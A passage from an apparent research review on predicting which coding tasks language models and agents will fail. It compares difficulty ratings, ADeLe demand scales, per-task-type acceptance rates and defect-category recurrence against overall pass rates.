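Using all the features improved the forecast on every benchmark. But these features include the tests and the correct solution, which a benchmark's designers have and a company usually doesn't have before the work begins. The ratings based only on the description are closer to what a company could use. They predicted better than the average success rate on three of the benchmarks and slightly worse on GSO, perhaps because a request to make a program faster doesn't indicate how hard the improvement will be to find.

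The last column is an upper limit for this method because its difficulty estimates use the results the researchers wanted to predict. Even the full set of features falls well short of this limit, so the features leave out much of what makes a task difficult.

The forecasts were weaker for benchmarks left out of the training data entirely, but the best feature-based method still did substantially better than a model's average success rate. Its AUROC was 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 for the average success rate. Ge and colleagues describe these difficulty estimates as a coarse first guess to be refined once some agents have attempted the new tasks.

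They also split an agent's ability into one number for the language model and one for the surrounding software, and added the two. This predicted results for new combinations of known models and known software with an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.852 when using only each task's average success rate. The forecast was therefore fairly accurate without assuming that a model works better with particular software or on particular tasks.

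Simpler features can predict failures on one benchmark but not on another. Sharifloo and colleagues measured the complexity of the correct solutions to 865 tasks, for example by their length and number of branches. On LiveCodeBench, which consists of contest problems, a single measure explained up to 32% of the variation in how many of six models failed a task. On HumanEval and MBPP, complexity explained almost none of it. A model can fail a task with a short solution if it mistakes the problem for a more familiar one. In one HumanEval task, the program has to find nested brackets inside a longer string. All six models treated it as the standard exercise of checking whether brackets are balanced, and failed.

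### ADeLe and profiles of ability

The most direct comparison between detailed profiles and an overall score comes from outside programming. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) introduces 18 scales for what a question demands. The scales run from 0 to 5 or more and cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as how unusual the question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which form a set called ADeLe, for annotated demand levels.

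The researchers gave the questions to 15 language models and used the answers to calculate each model's ability on each scale. An ability of 4 in logical reasoning means the model correctly answers about half of the questions at level 4. For each model, they also trained a predictor that estimates the chance of a correct answer from the demand ratings and how hard the answer is to guess.

An earlier version, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) published as a preprint under the same title, has the detailed figures. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones:

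| Basis for the prediction | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's average accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Numerical summary of the question's words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Language model trained on the question's text | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |

Average accuracy is bound to lose this comparison because it can't rank one question above another. The trained language model is a stronger baseline. It also predicted failures from the question, but without using categories, and it did just as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks. The ratings did better on new tasks, and their advantage was larger on new benchmarks. The predictor based on a numerical summary of the words became useless on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned the features of particular benchmarks.

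Zhou and colleagues found that the demand ratings predicted failures better than two existing taxonomies, one based on subject areas and the other on levels of learning. Six of the scales predicted failures almost as well as the full set.

One of their examples shows why a subject label can be too broad. A small DeepSeek model correctly answered 90.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, 61.8% of the easy olympiad problems in OlymMATH, and 13.3% of the hard ones. A forecaster who put all three sets under "mathematical reasoning" and used the failure rate from GSM8K would predict that the model fails 9.5% of the hardest problems, when it actually fails 86.7%. The formula for C and D also assumes that new tasks are about as hard as the old ones, in this case interface tasks. A company could partly guard against this error by dividing each category into levels of difficulty, although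 each level would then contain even fewer tasks.

ADeLe doesn't settle the matter for code. Its questions test language, science, law, mathematics and similar subjects, and none of the models works in a repository over many steps. The models are also now old, and on new benchmarks the predictions were less accurate for models that write out their reasoning. The AUROC was 0.710 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.826 for GPT-4o.

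Together with the results of Ge and colleagues, though, it provides fairly clear evidence that features someone can assess before the work begins are better than a model's pass rate at predicting which individual tasks it will fail. Those features were ratings of a task's difficulty and of what it demands. None of these studies used defect categories as features, so it is unknown whether they would improve the predictions. A researcher could find out by adding a feature to Ge and colleagues' method, such as the share of earlier models that wrote Interface defects on similar tasks, and checking whether the AUROC rises.

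### Do models change places when the work changes?

To choose between C and D, the company needs models whose ranking depends on the type of work. Sharifloo and colleagues' results contain one such case. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 31% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and Llama 3.3 failed 57%. On the hardest part of BigCodeBench, which requires many libraries, Claude failed 74% and Llama 68%. By the forecast formula, Llama would fail less often overall only if more than 83% of the work resembled those BigCodeBench tasks. The 6-point gap on those 148 tasks could be due to chance. Llama's advantage also often came from following the wording literally where the tests were unusually strict, which may not help it with a company's own work.

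CodeEval gives a similar impression. Some of its problems require a single function, and others require a class, which groups data with the functions that use it. Thirteen of the 15 models scored lower on classes. OpenAI's o4-mini beat Cohere's Command A on functions (91.6% to 87.1%) and trailed it on classes (82.2% to 84.0%), but the gap on classes is well within the margin of error. The clearest exception was an older Cohere model, Command R+, which scored 3.3% on functions and 50.2% on classes. Its overall score of 21.1% would poorly predict its performance on either. The difference may have more to do with the format of the model's answers than with its ability to program.

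The type of task has a large effect on whether maintainers of real projects accept an agent's work. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests by five agents. Maintainers merged 84.0% of pull requests for routine chores, 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance. The agents' overall acceptance rates partly reflect their different mixes of work. Fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's.

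The ranking of some agents changed with the type of task. Maintainers accepted 77.9% of OpenAI Codex's pull requests and 61.6% of Devin's overall, but Devin led on changes to tests, with 64.7% to 59.6%. On bug fixes, Codex led by 83.0% to 45.6%. Of 64 comparisons between two agents on one type of task, only six remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and five of those concerned bug fixes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) likewise found that Codex had the highest acceptance rate for most types of task, so a team choosing an agent by type of task would usually have made the same choice using the overall rate. Acceptance also depends on much besides defects, and the agents worked in different repositories.

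When the mix of work changes, a team should forecast failures with a separate rate for each type of task, provided it has enough tasks of each type and they resemble the new work. There is strong evidence that types of task differ in difficulty, by enough to make the overall pass rate a poor forecast of how many failures to expect. There is much less evidence that models differ enough in their particular strengths to change which one a team should choose. None of these studies used category rates from one mix of programming work to forecast failures on another and compared the error with that of the overall pass rate.

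The closest evidence again comes from ADeLe. If a predictor's estimated chances of success are accurate on average, a team can calculate the expected number of failures by adding up the chances of failure for all its planned tasks. This works like the formula for C and D, but with a separate estimate for each task. The average gap between ADeLe's predicted and actual success rates was 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues note that average accuracy forecasts well only when the questions come from the same mix as before.

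### What kind of defect will appear?

Predicting the kind of defect is the only use of defect categories for which pass rates are not an alternative. The question is whether knowing which defects earlier models wrote on a task helps predict which ones a new model will write on it.

Improta and colleagues have some evidence from their task set, CQBench. On each task, code from earlier models had shared a class of warning, either an ODC type or a numbered security weakness. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 600 of these tasks, and its code had a warning in the shared class on 62.8% of them. Its code had a warning of any class on 453 tasks, and 83.2% of those included a warning in the shared class.

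These percentages mean little without a base rate, which is how often Claude's warnings would match the shared type by chance. The study has only six ODC types, and some are much more common than others. Suppose their shares were 45%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 5% and 5%. If each task had one shared type and Claude's code had one warning, chance alone would produce a match in 0.45² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 28% of cases. With two random draws for the task and two for Claude's code, there would be at least one match in 68% of cases. Claude's code averaged 2.4 defect warnings on the tasks where it had any, though several warnings in one function often come from the same rule and so add fewer chances of a match than independent draws would.

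In C, one rule about neighbouring parameters produces most Interface warnings, so some matches may be almost automatic. This may help explain why C had the highest recurrence rate, at 71.0%, compared with 65.5% in Python and 52.0% in Java.

Improta and colleagues don't report a base rate, but their figures allow a rough comparison for security. Earlier models had shared a security weakness on 306 of the 600 tasks, and Claude's code had the same weakness on 146 of these (47.7%). Claude's code had security warnings on 181 tasks in total, so at most 35 of the other 294 tasks (12%) had one. Security warnings of any kind were therefore at least four times as common where earlier models had shared a weakness. This difference is too large to dismiss, though part of it may come from the programming language, because security warnings are much more common in C.

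The evidence is less clear for ODC types. Claude's code repeated the shared type on 57.3% of the 524 tasks that had one. To find the base rate, a researcher could shuffle the shared types among tasks in the same language and count how often Claude's warnings still matched. A simpler baseline would be to always guess the most common type in each language. If that guess were right nearly as often, a task's history would add little.

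The human-written functions would make another useful comparison. If they contain the shared class as often as Claude's code does, the task itself leads to that defect, but if they contain it less often, models have a weakness in common. Improta and colleagues report how often the human functions had any warning, but not how often the warning was in the shared class.

The experiment didn't include a pass-rate baseline either, since CQBench doesn't run the code, so the result can't show that categories predict failures better than pass rates. It does suggest that a team can use earlier models' mistakes to decide what to check in a new model's code, though the evidence is stronger for security weaknesses than for ODC types. For example, if several models have written command injections on a certain kind of task, it makes sense to check for them there, even if the new model has a higher pass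 rate.
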